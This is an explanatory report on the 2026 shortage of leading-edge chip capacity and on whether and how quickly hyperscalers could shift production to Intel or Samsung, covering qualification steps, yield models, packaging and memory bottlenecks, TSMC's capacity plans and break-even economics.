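# Would a compute shortage push hyperscalers to Intel and Samsung as leading-edge foundries, and how long would it take?

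## What is a leading-edge foundry, and what does qualifying one involve?

A foundry is a company, or a division of one, that manufactures chips which other companies have designed. Firms such as Nvidia and AMD design chips and own no factories. The foundry owns the factories, known as fabs, and in the purest form of the business it designs nothing of its own. Morris Chang founded the largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), on that idea. The leading edge is the newest manufacturing technology in or near volume production, which in 2026 means the 3 nm and 2 nm classes and their successors. (The nanometre figures are trade names by now and measure no particular part of a transistor.)

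TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced AI chips. In July 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) that leading-edge wafers, memory and substrates were all in severely short supply. That gives the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (here Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), a reason to have Intel or Samsung make some of their chips. How soon they could do so depends on who has to agree, and on how much testing is needed after a deal is signed before the chips can be used in a data centre.

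### Who makes an AI chip

An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations. A hyperscaler can buy accelerators from Nvidia or AMD, or have its own made, as Google does with its TPU. Producing its own chip involves five kinds of company.

The hyperscaler decides which models the chip must run, how much memory it needs and how much power it can draw from the rack. It usually designs the computing cores too. A design partner such as Broadcom, Marvell or MediaTek does much of the rest. The partner supplies circuit blocks that the hyperscaler would rather not develop, such as the fast links that move data on and off the chip, and turns the logical design into a physical layout. It often also orders the wafers and sells the hyperscaler finished parts. The foundry makes the silicon. A packager then joins several pieces of silicon and the memory close together in one package, which is called advanced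 packaging. TSMC does this in-house with its CoWoS technology, and Intel has a rival technology called EMIB. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes in stacks from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron.

These roles overlap. Samsung makes memory, runs a foundry and designs phone chips. Memory makers also now need foundries, because the bottom layer of a modern HBM stack, the base die, is a logic chip. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) lists HBM base dies among the new advanced orders at Samsung's foundry.

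So a hyperscaler can move to Intel through its chip supplier or design partner, without signing a contract with Intel itself. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market researcher IDC, names the AI customers driving demand for advanced foundry work as Nvidia and AMD, which sell accelerators, and Broadcom, a design partner. None of them is a cloud company. A second foundry also relieves only the shortage of silicon, so the extra chips would go unused if HBM or packaging limits output.

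### Which companies can make leading-edge chips

TSMC, Samsung and Intel are the three companies that sell 2 nm-class chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel's Panther Lake laptop processor and Samsung's Exynos 2600 phone processor reached the market in the first quarter of 2026, while analysts did not expect TSMC's first 2 nm device until the third quarter.

Sales, by contrast, are concentrated at TSMC, which took in nearly $40.2 billion, or 72.5% of foundry revenue, in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. Samsung came second with $3.26 billion, or 5.9%, and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. Counterpoint, another market researcher, put TSMC at 73% and Samsung at 7% in the first quarter, according to *대만 TSMC, 1분기 파운드리 점유율 73%…삼성전자는 7%* (권, 2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. Zeng's 2026 forecast for TSMC is only 44% because IDC counts a wider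 market that includes the output of companies making their own chips.

Intel does not appear in TrendForce's top ten. Its foundry division had revenue of $5.8 billion that quarter, but nearly all of it came from Intel itself. Outside customers accounted for only $293 million, less than the $432 million of the tenth-placed firm, Taiwan's PSMC.

These shares cover both old and new processes. SMIC, UMC and GlobalFoundries sell mostly or entirely older technology, so TSMC's share of the leading edge alone must be higher. TrendForce put TSMC at 70.2% in the second quarter of 2025 (quoted in LaPedus's *TSMC Gains Foundry Share But Others Lose Ground*), so TSMC gained more than two points in a year of tightening supply. Samsung's share was slipping at the end of that year. This is weak evidence against a shift to other foundries, because revenue trails a customer's decision by a year or more.

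### From process to volume production

Chip designers first choose a process, or node, which is one generation of manufacturing technology with its own transistors, materials and sequence of steps. TSMC's newest processes are N3 and N2. Intel has 18A, an improved version called 18A-P, and the upcoming 14A. Samsung's 2 nm process is SF2. A layout drawn for one process will not work on another, so moving a design between them means redoing much of the physical design.

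Chip designers work with a manufacturing process through a process design kit (PDK). *Intel 14A Chip Process Advances Toward Production With PDK 0.9* (Killian, 2026) describes a PDK as a rulebook and toolkit that turns what the factory can do into components that design software understands. Version 0.5 is good enough for early work, 0.9 for near-final design and 1.0 for the final design. The numbers in an early kit may still change, and designers then have to revise finished layout. Intel completed version 0.5 for 14A by July 2026 and had released 0.9 by early November. According to Killian, Intel has checked the rules and models in 0.9 against real test chips, whereas earlier figures can rest on simulation.

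At tape-out, the customer sends its finished design to the foundry, which turns it into photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer. By then the customer has spent a lot of money it cannot recover. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on designing accelerators out of small dies, lists photomasks, validation hardware, licences for circuit blocks, design software and work to adapt the customer's own software among the costs before mass production.

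Chip manufacturing starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across and less than a millimetre thick. Machines print many copies of the same circuit across its surface, layer by layer, and a saw then cuts the wafer into dies, rectangles that each carry one copy. An accelerator may contain one die or several.

The first batches are risk production, small runs made before the process is fully proven, so some of the wafers may be worthless. Intel's 18A-P reached this stage in June 2026. The last stage is volume production, which means steady output in the quantity and quality a product needs. For 14A, Intel plans risk production of its own products in the second half of 2027 and high volume in 2028. Even on Intel's own schedule, more than a year separates a near-final PDK from volume production.

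### Five steps from interest to supply

Foundry announcements often mention "engagements", which can mean anything from reading a process design kit (PDK) to placing an order. It helps to know which of five steps the buyer has reached and what it would lose by withdrawing now.

| Step | What has happened | What the buyer loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Its engineers are studying the PDK and measuring test chips | Staff time |
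| Contract | It has signed to make a product on a named process | Whatever the terms impose, which outsiders seldom learn |
| Tape-out | It has sent the foundry a finished design | The masks and most of the layout work |
| Qualified chips | It has tested the foundry's chips and accepted them for a product | A proven source of supply |
| Volume production | The foundry is delivering steadily | Chips it is already counting on |

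According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel says it has two prospective customers for 14A*, both customers were at the evaluation step in January 2026, working with PDK 0.5 and looking at test chips, and neither had committed. Amazon and Google's reported interest in Samsung, which Lee (2026) described in December in *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, also counts as evaluation until one of them signs.

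An example of the contract step came on 18 November, when Tan told a conference in Austin that Intel had just signed its first outside customer for 18A. Intel's technology chief later specified that the process was 18A-P. 박 (2026), in the iNews24 article *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*, noted that Intel did not name the customer or give a volume or a date for mass production, which makes the effect on revenue impossible to judge. This difficulty is typical of the contract step, because a large prepaid order can sound the same as a contract that is closer to an option.

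On the same day, Microsoft publicly adopted Intel's EMIB packaging for chips of its own design. This deal needs a separate grade. Intel can package silicon made by TSMC, so a packaging contract moves no wafers away from TSMC.

Most of the uncertainty is in the fourth step, qualification, which is the testing after which a customer accepts a foundry's chips for use in a product. It starts at the foundry, where probes measure simple test structures in the gaps between dies and then run test patterns through every die on the wafer. Once the chips are packaged, the customer's engineers check that each function works and that speed and power match the PDK's models. They run samples hot and at raised voltage for weeks to bring out early failures, and they run real workloads in servers. They repeat this on chips from several batches, since one good batch may be luck. For an accelerator, the whole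 package has to pass, including the memory.

A design fault found at this point has to be corrected, which requires new masks and another run through the fab. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said that the Core Series 3 laptop chips, the first on 18A, went to market on their "A-stepping", the first full version of the masks. Some designs need further versions. A customer that wants the same product from two foundries must qualify it at each, because passing at TSMC doesn't show that a chip made by Samsung will pass.

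### Yield, and why large dies are hard

Yield is the share of working dies on a wafer. Foundries generally charge by the wafer, so the customer also pays for the dies that fail. A chip that passes every test can therefore still be a bad purchase if the yield is too low.

The simplest estimate treats fatal defects (a stray particle, a broken wire) as points scattered at random over the wafer. If there are $D_0$ of them per square centimetre on average, a die of area $A$ catches $A \times D_0$ on average, and the chance that it catches none is

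$$Y = e^{-A \times D_0}$$

With $D_0 = 0.2$, yield is about 82% for a 1 cm² die and about 20% for an 8 cm² die, the size of a large accelerator die.

Large dies also fit a round wafer badly. A standard approximation, which *SIAM* (2021), a paper on accelerators built from small dies, uses together with the yield formula, gives the number of whole dies on a wafer of diameter $D$:

$$N = \pi D \left( \frac{D}{4A} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2A}} \right)$$

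The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. For an 800 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, the terms are 88 and 24, which leaves about 64 candidate dies. When *SIAM* checked the two formulas together against the cost of commercial processors, the estimate was 98% accurate, but that check used a 296 mm² die on a wafer half as wide as today's.

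| Die area | Candidates per wafer | Working dies at $D_0 = 0.2$ | Working dies at $D_0 = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 640 | 524 (82%) | 579 (90%) |
| 2 cm² | 306 | 205 (67%) | 250 (82%) |
| 8 cm² | 64 | 13 (20%) | 29 (45%) |

Halving the defect density gives the maker of a small die about a tenth more working chips, but it gives the maker of an 8 cm² die more than twice as many. The same process can therefore be commercially viable for phone chips but not for accelerators, so a yield figure is of little use without the die size.

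The formula is somewhat too gloomy, because real defects cluster. When several land on one die, they spare others. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips made of several dies, uses a formula common in industry that allows for this,

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{A \times D_0}{c}\right)^{-c}$$

in which a smaller $c$ stands for stronger clustering. With $c = 3$, say, the 8 cm² die yields 28% where the simple formula gives 20%; the 1 cm² die hardly changes.

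Designers have two ways to raise that yield substantially. One is to include spare circuits. Most of an accelerator consists of many copies of the same core, so a designer can include more cores than the product needs and switch off the ones that fail. Suppose these cores take up 6 of the die's 8 cm², with enough spares to absorb any defects there. Then only defects in the other 2 cm² can ruin the die, and the yield rises from 20% to 67%. With spares for only two failed cores, the yield is still at least 59%. Everyone who makes dies this large, including Nvidia and Google, relies on some version of this method, so the basic formula poorly predicts the yield of any particular accelerator.

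The other is to split the design into small dies, or chiplets, test them, and join only the good ones in the package. At $D_0 = 0.2$, cutting the 8 cm² die into four of 2 cm² lets one wafer supply about 51 working sets of four, compared with 13 working large dies. This gain depends on testing before assembly, because the chance that four untested dies all work is 0.67 to the fourth power, or 20%, the same as for the large die. In practice the gain is smaller, since the links between dies take up area and packaging failures waste good dies. Chiplets also make the customer more dependent on advanced packaging, which is scarce.

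### When a process is ready for customers

A company that makes its own chips can adapt the design to its process, sell flawed dies as cheaper models, and accept lower margins from poor yields while its engineers work together to fix the problems. An outside customer has only the process design kit (PDK), a library of licensed circuit blocks, and the foundry's commitments on yield, price and dates. The process is therefore customer-ready only when those are enough for a designer who has never worked with the factory.

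Tan calls Intel's success with its own 18A products "important validation" for outside customers. This is reasonable, because Intel learns about the fab's defects from every wafer, including its own, and 18A-P keeps the design rules of 18A. In the second quarter of 2026, 18A output ran about 25% above target, and the cost of the main Panther Lake model had halved since January. But these results tell us more about the factory than about the PDK or the service around it. After the October earnings call, Hsiao (2026) found in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that Intel's programmes for external customers remained unfinished while its factories improved. Panther Lake and the Exynos 2600 also use small dies, near the top row of the table above, while an accelerator customer needs evidence about the large dies in the bottom row.

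## How short is leading-edge capacity, and why is more not built at once?

A buyer that could get every wafer it wanted from TSMC would have little reason to accept a less proven process elsewhere. The incentive to use Intel or Samsung therefore depends on how large TSMC's shortfall is and how long it lasts.

TSMC won't put a number on the shortfall. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July 2026, a Deutsche Bank analyst said investors assumed that demand for 3 nm and newer processes exceeded supply by 30% to 50%, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said only that the gap was "very big". By the next call, on 15 October, the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*.

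Foundries have reasons to talk up demand, since customers who fear a shortage order early, but TSMC's sales also suggest that demand is strong. TSMC (2026) reported that August revenue was 53.3% higher than in August 2025, while revenue for the first eight months was up 39.3%, so growth was speeding up. Sales don't measure unmet demand, though, and the evidence for that comes almost entirely from the companies involved.

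### Wafers, packaging, memory, substrates and power

On TSMC's January earnings call, management said that its own wafer supply, rather than power, was the main bottleneck for AI, and that cloud companies were asking TSMC directly for capacity (Statementdog, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). Since then, demand has also grown from agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. These systems need more ordinary server processors (CPUs) beside the accelerators, and chip companies make both on the same leading-edge processes. Intel's own factories are also short of capacity. Its finance chief, Zinsner, said in July that demand for server CPUs continued to "far outpace" supply.

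The shortage is clearest at 3 nm. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once it reached the planned level, but it is now building more N3 fabs while also expanding N2. N3 made up 33% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30% a quarter earlier, and N2 made up 8%, up from 3%.

By July, advanced packaging had become at least as tight as wafer supply. Wei told analysts that TSMC's packaging capacity "is so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and he seemed to think the shortage was larger there than in wafers. Testing equipment was also short, because some new products need more of it.

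The evidence on HBM is less direct. In July, Intel expected PC sales to fall by a low double-digit percentage in 2026 because of memory prices and supply, and HBM competes with PC memory for the same factories. An accelerator with eight stacks of twelve dies uses 96 memory dies and only a handful of logic dies, so a modest rise in accelerator output takes a lot of memory away from other products. Memory makers' profits also show how scarce memory is. Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin (the share of sales left after the cost of making the product), compared with 67.7% at TSMC. However, that margin covers all of the company's memory, so it is weak evidence about HBM in particular.

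Substrates are the small, many-layered circuit boards on which finished packages sit. Intel said in July that it was securing its own supply of substrates and memory. Substrates are more important for Intel's EMIB packaging because it links neighbouring dies through slivers of silicon buried in the substrate. A customer that moves from CoWoS to EMIB no longer has to wait for CoWoS capacity, but it increases the load on substrate makers.

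Power is the most disputed of the five. TSMC played it down in January, but the headline of DIGITIMES's *台積電魏哲家打包票「不亂漲價」 AI瓶頸首重電力與半導體產能* (2026), which reports Wei's remarks after the June shareholder meeting, lists it ahead of chip capacity among the bottlenecks. TSMC has since sent its own teams to the United States to check data centres' progress and electricity supply. Wei said in October that the findings were good and that the cloud companies were well prepared. Site visits can show that buildings now under construction will have power, but they are much weaker evidence about 2028, and TSMC has an interest in a favourable finding because it wants to sell the chips.

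### Why output follows the scarcest input

An accelerator needs all of its parts, so a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another. If $W$, $P$, $M$ and $S$ are the supplies of wafers, packaging, memory and substrates, and $w$, $p$, $m$ and $s$ are the amounts that one accelerator uses, the number of accelerators that the industry can finish is

$$N = \min\left(\frac{W}{w}, \frac{P}{p}, \frac{M}{m}, \frac{S}{s}\right)$$

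Power then limits how many accelerators anyone can switch on. The figures below, in millions a year, are invented to illustrate how many a second supplier would add.

| Input | Supply today | With 2 million more from a second foundry | With 2 million more from a second packager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Packaging | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| HBM | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Substrates | 11 | 11 | 11 |
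| Accelerators finished | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |

The second foundry adds no accelerators here, even though wafers are scarce. The second packager adds half a million, after which high-bandwidth memory (HBM) becomes the limit. Extra wafers increase output only after the packaging and HBM limits have both eased.

Real production is a little more flexible than this. A designer can offer a version with less memory, and wafers can wait in storage for a packaging slot. Many chips, notably most server CPUs, need neither CoWoS nor HBM, so a second foundry that makes CPUs adds to supply immediately. Moving a CPU from TSMC to Intel also frees leading-edge wafers at TSMC, but this increases accelerator output only if wafers are the constraint.

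Packaging was probably the bottleneck in mid-2026. The best evidence is that when analysts asked Wei about EMIB-T, the newer version of Intel's packaging, he welcomed it, saying it would let his customers package more TSMC wafers and so help TSMC's wafer business. This makes sense only if customers have, or could get, more wafers than they can package. A packaging shortage would also explain why Microsoft's public move to Intel in November was for packaging.

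Leading-edge wafers or HBM will probably become the scarcest input for accelerators in 2027, because Intel plans to raise EMIB-T output for its customers that year and TSMC is also spending on packaging. TSMC's forecast of a tighter 2027 is consistent with a wafer shortage, though the company didn't break the forecast down by input. A good deal of new wafer capacity is scheduled to arrive by 2028, but neither TSMC nor Intel has given a date for relief in memory or substrates. Intel's Tan said only that the shortages would last "for the foreseeable future". A hyperscaler that signs with a second foundry now therefore runs some risk that its wafers will arrive in a year when memory is the limit.

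### How TSMC decides how much to build

TSMC starts by asking chip designers, and then the designers' own customers, mainly the cloud companies, what they will need. It adds up the answers and compares the total with its own estimate of the whole market. Wei said in July that the total is always too high because "all the truth together is not a truth."

Chip designers' forecasts can add up to more than real demand, even if each is honest, because they overlap. Suppose cloud companies will buy 100 units of accelerators, and three designers each expect to win half of that business. Their forecasts add up to 150. Rationing makes the problem worse, since a customer that expects to receive two thirds of its order has a reason to order 50% more than it needs. TSMC has to guess how much demand would disappear if chips became easy to get. It checks on data-centre buildings and racks because chips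 with no data centre to go to will end up in inventory and reduce the next year's orders.

TSMC also has to forecast demand years in advance. Wei says it takes more than five years to develop a process and the products for it, prepare the capacity and reach high volume, and five to seven years for A14, the successor to N2. Adding a fab for a process that already works takes less time, but still relies on a forecast of demand several years ahead. The AI systems that set off this year's surge in demand for CPUs were barely on sale when TSMC was planning its 2026 capacity.

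So far TSMC has kept raising its bet.

| When | Capital spending, as TSMC announced it |
|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | $40.9 billion |
| January 2026, plan for 2026 | $52–56 billion |
| April 2026 | towards the top of that range |
| July 2026 | $60–64 billion |
| October 2026 | unchanged |

The 2025 figure comes from Longport, and the later ones come from TSMC's calls. Between 70% and 80% of the 2026 budget goes to advanced processes, and 10% to 20% goes to packaging, testing and mask making. The middle of the July range is about 50% above 2025, though Wei said that part of the increase was due to higher tool prices.

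TSMC's capital spending is growing roughly in step with its sales, not far ahead of them. The company expects revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026, which implies sales of roughly $176 billion. Capital spending would then be about 35% of sales, compared with about a third in 2025.

Lack of money does not explain why TSMC isn't building more capacity at once. In the third quarter it generated about NT$920 billion in cash from operations and spent less than half of that, NT$443 billion, on capital projects. At the end of September it held about $126 billion in cash and securities. Its margin target doesn't explain much either. In January management called a long-term gross margin of 56% or more attainable, and the actual margin has since run about ten percentage points higher, even though the new N2 lines and the overseas fabs pull it down. TSMC could run some factories well below capacity and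 still reach 56%.

The two remaining explanations are caution and physical limits, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In July TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottleneck in the company's expansion because it books tools well in advance. In October he acknowledged that tool supply was tight, and TSMC's capital spending in dollars was lower in the third quarter than in the second. Intel was "aggressively locking in" its own tool orders. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that ASML, the only maker of the EUV lithography machines that print the finest layers, had just announced an expansion of capacity for 2028. If tools are the limit, Intel and Samsung are waiting for the same ones, and a second foundry could add less to total supply than its plans suggest.

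### What TSMC is adding

TSMC gave the fullest list of projects on its October call, which 张 reported in Chinese for the financial outlet Wallstreetcn in *台积电法说会*. Wei said that nearly 20 fabs were under construction worldwide. Over the next few years, TSMC plans 13 in Taiwan, for leading-edge processes and packaging, and another five or six abroad.

At 3 nm, a new fab in Tainan should reach volume production in the first half of 2027. TSMC has just added another there, due in the first half of 2028, and a fab in Japan should follow during 2028. Arizona's second fab is due between these dates. TSMC is also converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work, which is faster than building a fab but reduces supply for 5 nm customers. At 2 nm, the company expects annual capacity to more than double in 2027. On the July call, an analyst recalled that TSMC had earlier shown 2 nm capacity growing by about 70% a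 year from 2026 to 2028, which would nearly triple it in two years. Wei replied that the figure was now bigger.

TSMC says its total capacity has historically grown by only a mid to high single-digit percentage a year. Most of what it adds from now on will be at the leading edge, so the capacity used for accelerators is growing several times faster than the total.

Wei also said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. He had been in talks about using capacity at Terafab, the chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, on the condition that TSMC runs any plant it uses. Analysts had been treating Terafab as a future competitor. Wei's offer is a sign of how far TSMC will go for extra capacity. It also suggests that TSMC may respond to a challenger's new factory by trying to fill it with TSMC orders.

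### Prices, and who gets the wafers

TSMC has chosen not to raise prices steeply enough to drive some buyers away, which is how a shortage this large would end in most markets. Wei promised shareholders in June not to raise prices arbitrarily, and in July he said that customers could not survive a price four or five times higher. This leaves plenty of room for ordinary increases, and the headline of a TechSpot story on the June remarks, linked from the site's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026), calls price rises "likely". TSMC has published no price list, so outsiders cannot say how much more its customers pay than a year ago. Its gross margin rose from 62.3% in the last quarter of 2025 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, but management attributed this mainly to lower costs and fuller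 factories.

After the October call, supply-chain sources told Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly. Wei said on the call that semiconductors' share of supply-chain value would keep rising and that TSMC would have more opportunity to capture value. TSMC seems to be preparing its customers for higher prices.

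As long as wafer prices stay below the level at which demand would match supply, TSMC has to allocate wafers some other way. Foundries and their customers have three main tools for this.

A reservation is the loosest commitment. The customer gives a forecast, and the foundry sets aside part of its future output. If the customer later wants less, it may lose only goodwill and its place in the next round. With a prepayment, the customer pays before the wafers are made, and the foundry deducts the money from later bills. A long-term agreement fixes volumes for several years and sometimes prices as well. Under the strictest kind, called take-or-pay, the customer owes money for the agreed volume even if it doesn't take the chips.

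TSMC doesn't disclose which of these it uses with which customers. Wei said TSMC works with customers to allocate wafers and balance CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators, which all use the same leading-edge processes. Customers with the largest orders and the longest track records have the most influence in that negotiation. TechSpot, citing Nikkei Asia, reported in June that Apple and Nvidia had already booked TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below, and that AMD was working with Samsung for this reason. Apple and Nvidia can't have booked all of it, since Wei was still dividing wafers among several kinds of chip a month later, but they are probably first in line.

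The customers who lose out have smaller orders, came late, or sell products that don't earn enough to justify competing for wafers. An analyst from the research firm Arete said on the July call that TSMC's five largest customers were taking a larger share than ever before. Wei wasn't worried, and pointed to the many new companies entering the AI business. Phone and PC makers seem to have a different problem, as rising component prices have weakened demand for their products and they need fewer wafers.

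A hyperscaler's place in the queue depends mostly on that of its chip supplier or design partner. If it also designs its own chip, that chip competes for wafers with the Nvidia GPUs it has on order. Going directly to TSMC, as the cloud companies did by January, helps them argue for a larger total number of wafers but doesn't itself create any. A second foundry would add wafers, which may be worth more than a lower price to a company near the back of the queue.

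### Why a challenger waits for orders and customers wait for proof

Intel and Samsung could not easily take advantage of a shortage because they do not have proven factories standing empty. They would have to invest first, since customers want to see working chips before they commit. Both sides would gain if they moved together, but either would lose heavily by moving alone.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a block of capacity costs $10 billion, lasts five years, and earns $3 billion a year above its running costs when full. If it stays full for all five years, it earns $15 billion, a profit of $5 billion ignoring interest.

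TSMC can count on filling the block at first, but it fears that demand will fade. If orders stop after two years, it will have earned $6 billion, leaving a net loss of $4 billion. Building is profitable on average if the chance that demand lasts is above 4 in 9, or about 44%.

The challenger has a worse downside, because it may attract no customers and lose the whole $10 billion. With the same profit in the good case, it needs a 67% chance of filling the block before building makes sense. So the same demand forecast can justify a new fab at TSMC but not at Samsung or Intel. The required chance is even higher if the challenger has to offer a discount to win customers.

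Contracts can move some of this risk to the buyer. If a customer prepays $4 billion that it forfeits by cancelling, the challenger's worst loss falls to $6 billion and the chance of strong demand it needs drops to 55%. A take-or-pay contract for $2 billion a year over five years covers the whole $10 billion, so the customer bears all the risk of weak demand. That may be reasonable, because a hyperscaler knows its own data centre plans better than any foundry does.

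The contract gives the foundry less protection against the risk that the chips don't work. It normally releases the buyer if the dies miss their targets for speed or yield, and the foundry usually returns any prepayment. For a challenger, this risk is the larger worry, and it's also why customers hesitate to sign. Prepayment and take-or-pay therefore work best for a factory whose process customers already trust, which in 2026 mostly means TSMC.

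A company that sells its own chips can start without a large outside order by using those chips to fill the fab and prove the process. Intel committed to high volume on 14A partly because of demand for its own products. Even so, Zinsner said the company would keep matching its spending tightly to customer demand, while raising its 2026 capital budget to more than $20 billion. That budget is about a third of TSMC's, and most of it has to serve Intel's own sales.

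Customers can also start small, with test chips or a minor part of a larger package. Some analysts think a customer that trusts Intel to package its accelerators may later trust it to make the silicon. Wei rejected this in July, saying that wafers and packaging are separate businesses, and that otherwise ASE, a large packaging company, would be expected to start competing in wafers. The comparison is weak because ASE has no leading-edge fabs and Intel does. But he is right that customers can't judge the defect density of 18A-P from a good packaging record.

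On competition more broadly, Wei said that money and government support don't replace technology, manufacturing skill and customer trust. He quoted a customer who told him that choosing a foundry isn't like buying milk at 7-Eleven, where you can go to the next shop if you don't like it. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but this fairly describes why a shortage of capacity doesn't quickly lead to orders for a foundry whose quality is in question.

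### How long will the shortage last?

Wei said in July that he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he wasn't sure whether it would dip in between. Intel forecast strong growth in server CPU volumes in 2026 and 2027, with momentum continuing into 2028. On the July call, the Deutsche Bank analyst said investors thought the gap was "sort of solvable" over three or four years, which would close it in 2029 or 2030. Forecasts of TSMC's investment suggest a large increase in supply towards the end of that period. According to 张, Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to spend $85 billion in 2027 and UBS expects $90 billion, while the average in Bloomberg's survey is $75 billion. TSMC says it is too early to give a figure.

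How long the gap takes to close depends on two growth rates. If demand exceeds supply by a fraction $g$ today, and demand grows at rate $d$ and supply at rate $s$ each year, the gap closes after

$$t = \frac{\ln(1+g)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+s}{1+d}\right)}$$

years. The table takes the investors' range for $g$ and assumes that leading-edge supply grows by 35% a year. This is a guess that lies between the 25% a year that TSMC had shown for 3 nm and 5 nm together and the 70% for 2 nm.

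| Growth in demand per year | Gap of 30% today | Gap of 40% | Gap of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 years | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 15% | 1.6 years | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 25% | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 35% | never | never | never |

Within the range that investors assumed, how long the shortage lasts depends much more on how fast demand grows than on the size of today's gap. Predicting when it will end therefore requires predicting AI spending. If demand stopped growing, the shortage would be over by early 2028, even from a 50% gap. If demand grew by 25% a year, the shortage would last into the 2030s in the worst case.

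The case for an early end grew stronger in the autumn. In October chip shares fell sharply across Asia as investors worried that AI companies would slow their development, that returns wouldn't cover the cost, and that rising interest rates would make it harder to raise money. On the day of TSMC's call, Taiwan's share index had its sixth-largest fall in points ever, according to a story listed beside Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In late November the premier called in finance and industry representatives to steady confidence. TSMC senior vice-president 侯永清 told them that short-term swings hadn't changed the growth trend, and the headline of DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026) describes advanced capacity as still short of demand.

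Some of the demand also depends on financing from the sellers. The Arete analyst noted in July that TSMC's direct customers were lending to and investing in their own buyers. Wei said that TSMC does not do this. If the funding stopped, the orders it supports would disappear, as would the extra orders that customers place only because they expect rationing. Demand could then fall much faster than the number of data centres under construction would suggest.

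TSMC says it has already allowed for this. It told analysts in October that it had examined the cloud companies' capital spending, construction progress, finances and access to electricity, and that its own estimate of demand still exceeded supply. It saw no sign of a slowdown. These checks are better evidence than a customer's forecast, and the company was about to invest tens of billions of dollars based on them. But they cover projects that already have funding, so they would not detect a decision in 2027 not to start the next round.

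New fabs alone are unlikely to close the gap before 2028, so an earlier end to the shortage seems to require a fall in demand. TSMC is doubling 2 nm output in 2027 and opening 3 nm fabs at a steady rate through 2028, and phone and PC makers want fewer chips, which could end the shortage sooner than investors expect. But chipmaking tools are in short supply, and TSMC expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026.

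A dip in demand would hurt Intel and Samsung more than TSMC. Customers that had split their orders could again get all they needed from TSMC, and they would find it easier to cut the newer foundry unless their contracts made them pay anyway. A challenger that builds capacity for 2028 is betting that the shortage will last until then, and so is a buyer that signs a take-or-pay contract.

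## When is a second foundry worth the cost to a hyperscaler?

A hyperscaler that signs with Intel or Samsung pays most of the cost early and gets no benefit until the chips arrive. If the shortage ends before then, the hyperscaler has paid for a second version of a chip that TSMC can by then make in any quantity. So the decision depends mainly on whether the shortage will outlast the wait for chips, and then on what a second foundry is worth when there is no shortage.

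### What the move costs

A chip's logical design, the description of what each circuit does, carries over to a new foundry with little change, but engineers have to place and wire the circuits again and check that signals still arrive on time. They also have to replace the licensed blocks, such as memory arrays and the links to HBM, with versions built for the new process. The buyer pays a new licence fee for each block, or pays someone to develop the block if nobody offers a version for that process. The buyer also needs a new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars at the leading edge, and has to buy some of them again if testing reveals a fault.

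The most widely quoted estimates of the total, from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), are a little under $600 million for a 3 nm chip and about $725 million for a 2 nm chip. They describe a large chip designed from scratch and include its software, most of which can be reused at another foundry, so porting a finished design should cost a good deal less. But they don't count the work on the next generation that engineers would miss while spending a year porting this one. That loss may matter more to a hyperscaler than the money, because its chip teams are small compared with Nvidia's.

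Wafer prices are also estimates. Reuters reported in October 2024 that a 3 nm wafer cost about $23,000, and press reports since then have put a 2 nm wafer near $30,000. Reports in 2025 said Samsung was offering 2 nm wafers at about $20,000. All these figures predate the worst of the shortage, so TSMC's prices are probably higher now.

The buyer may also lose some standing with TSMC, which decides how many wafers the buyer gets in the meantime. For example, Reuters reported that TSMC had been selling 3 nm wafers to Intel at a discount of about 40%, and withdrew it after Intel's then chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, spoke publicly about the risk of relying on Taiwan. Intel also competes with TSMC, so TSMC might treat a cloud company more gently. There is no public case of TSMC cutting a customer's allocation for using a second foundry, but a customer in a long queue has reason to worry about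 it.

### The break-even rule

Let $F$ be the fixed cost of the move, $L$ the lead time in months from signing to the first deliveries, $q$ the number of extra accelerators that then arrive each month, and $v$ the net value of each. The buyer gains nothing for the first $L$ months and $q \times v$ a month after that, as long as the shortage continues. To recover its money it needs a shortage that lasts at least

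$$T = L + \frac{F}{q \times v}$$

months from the day it signs.

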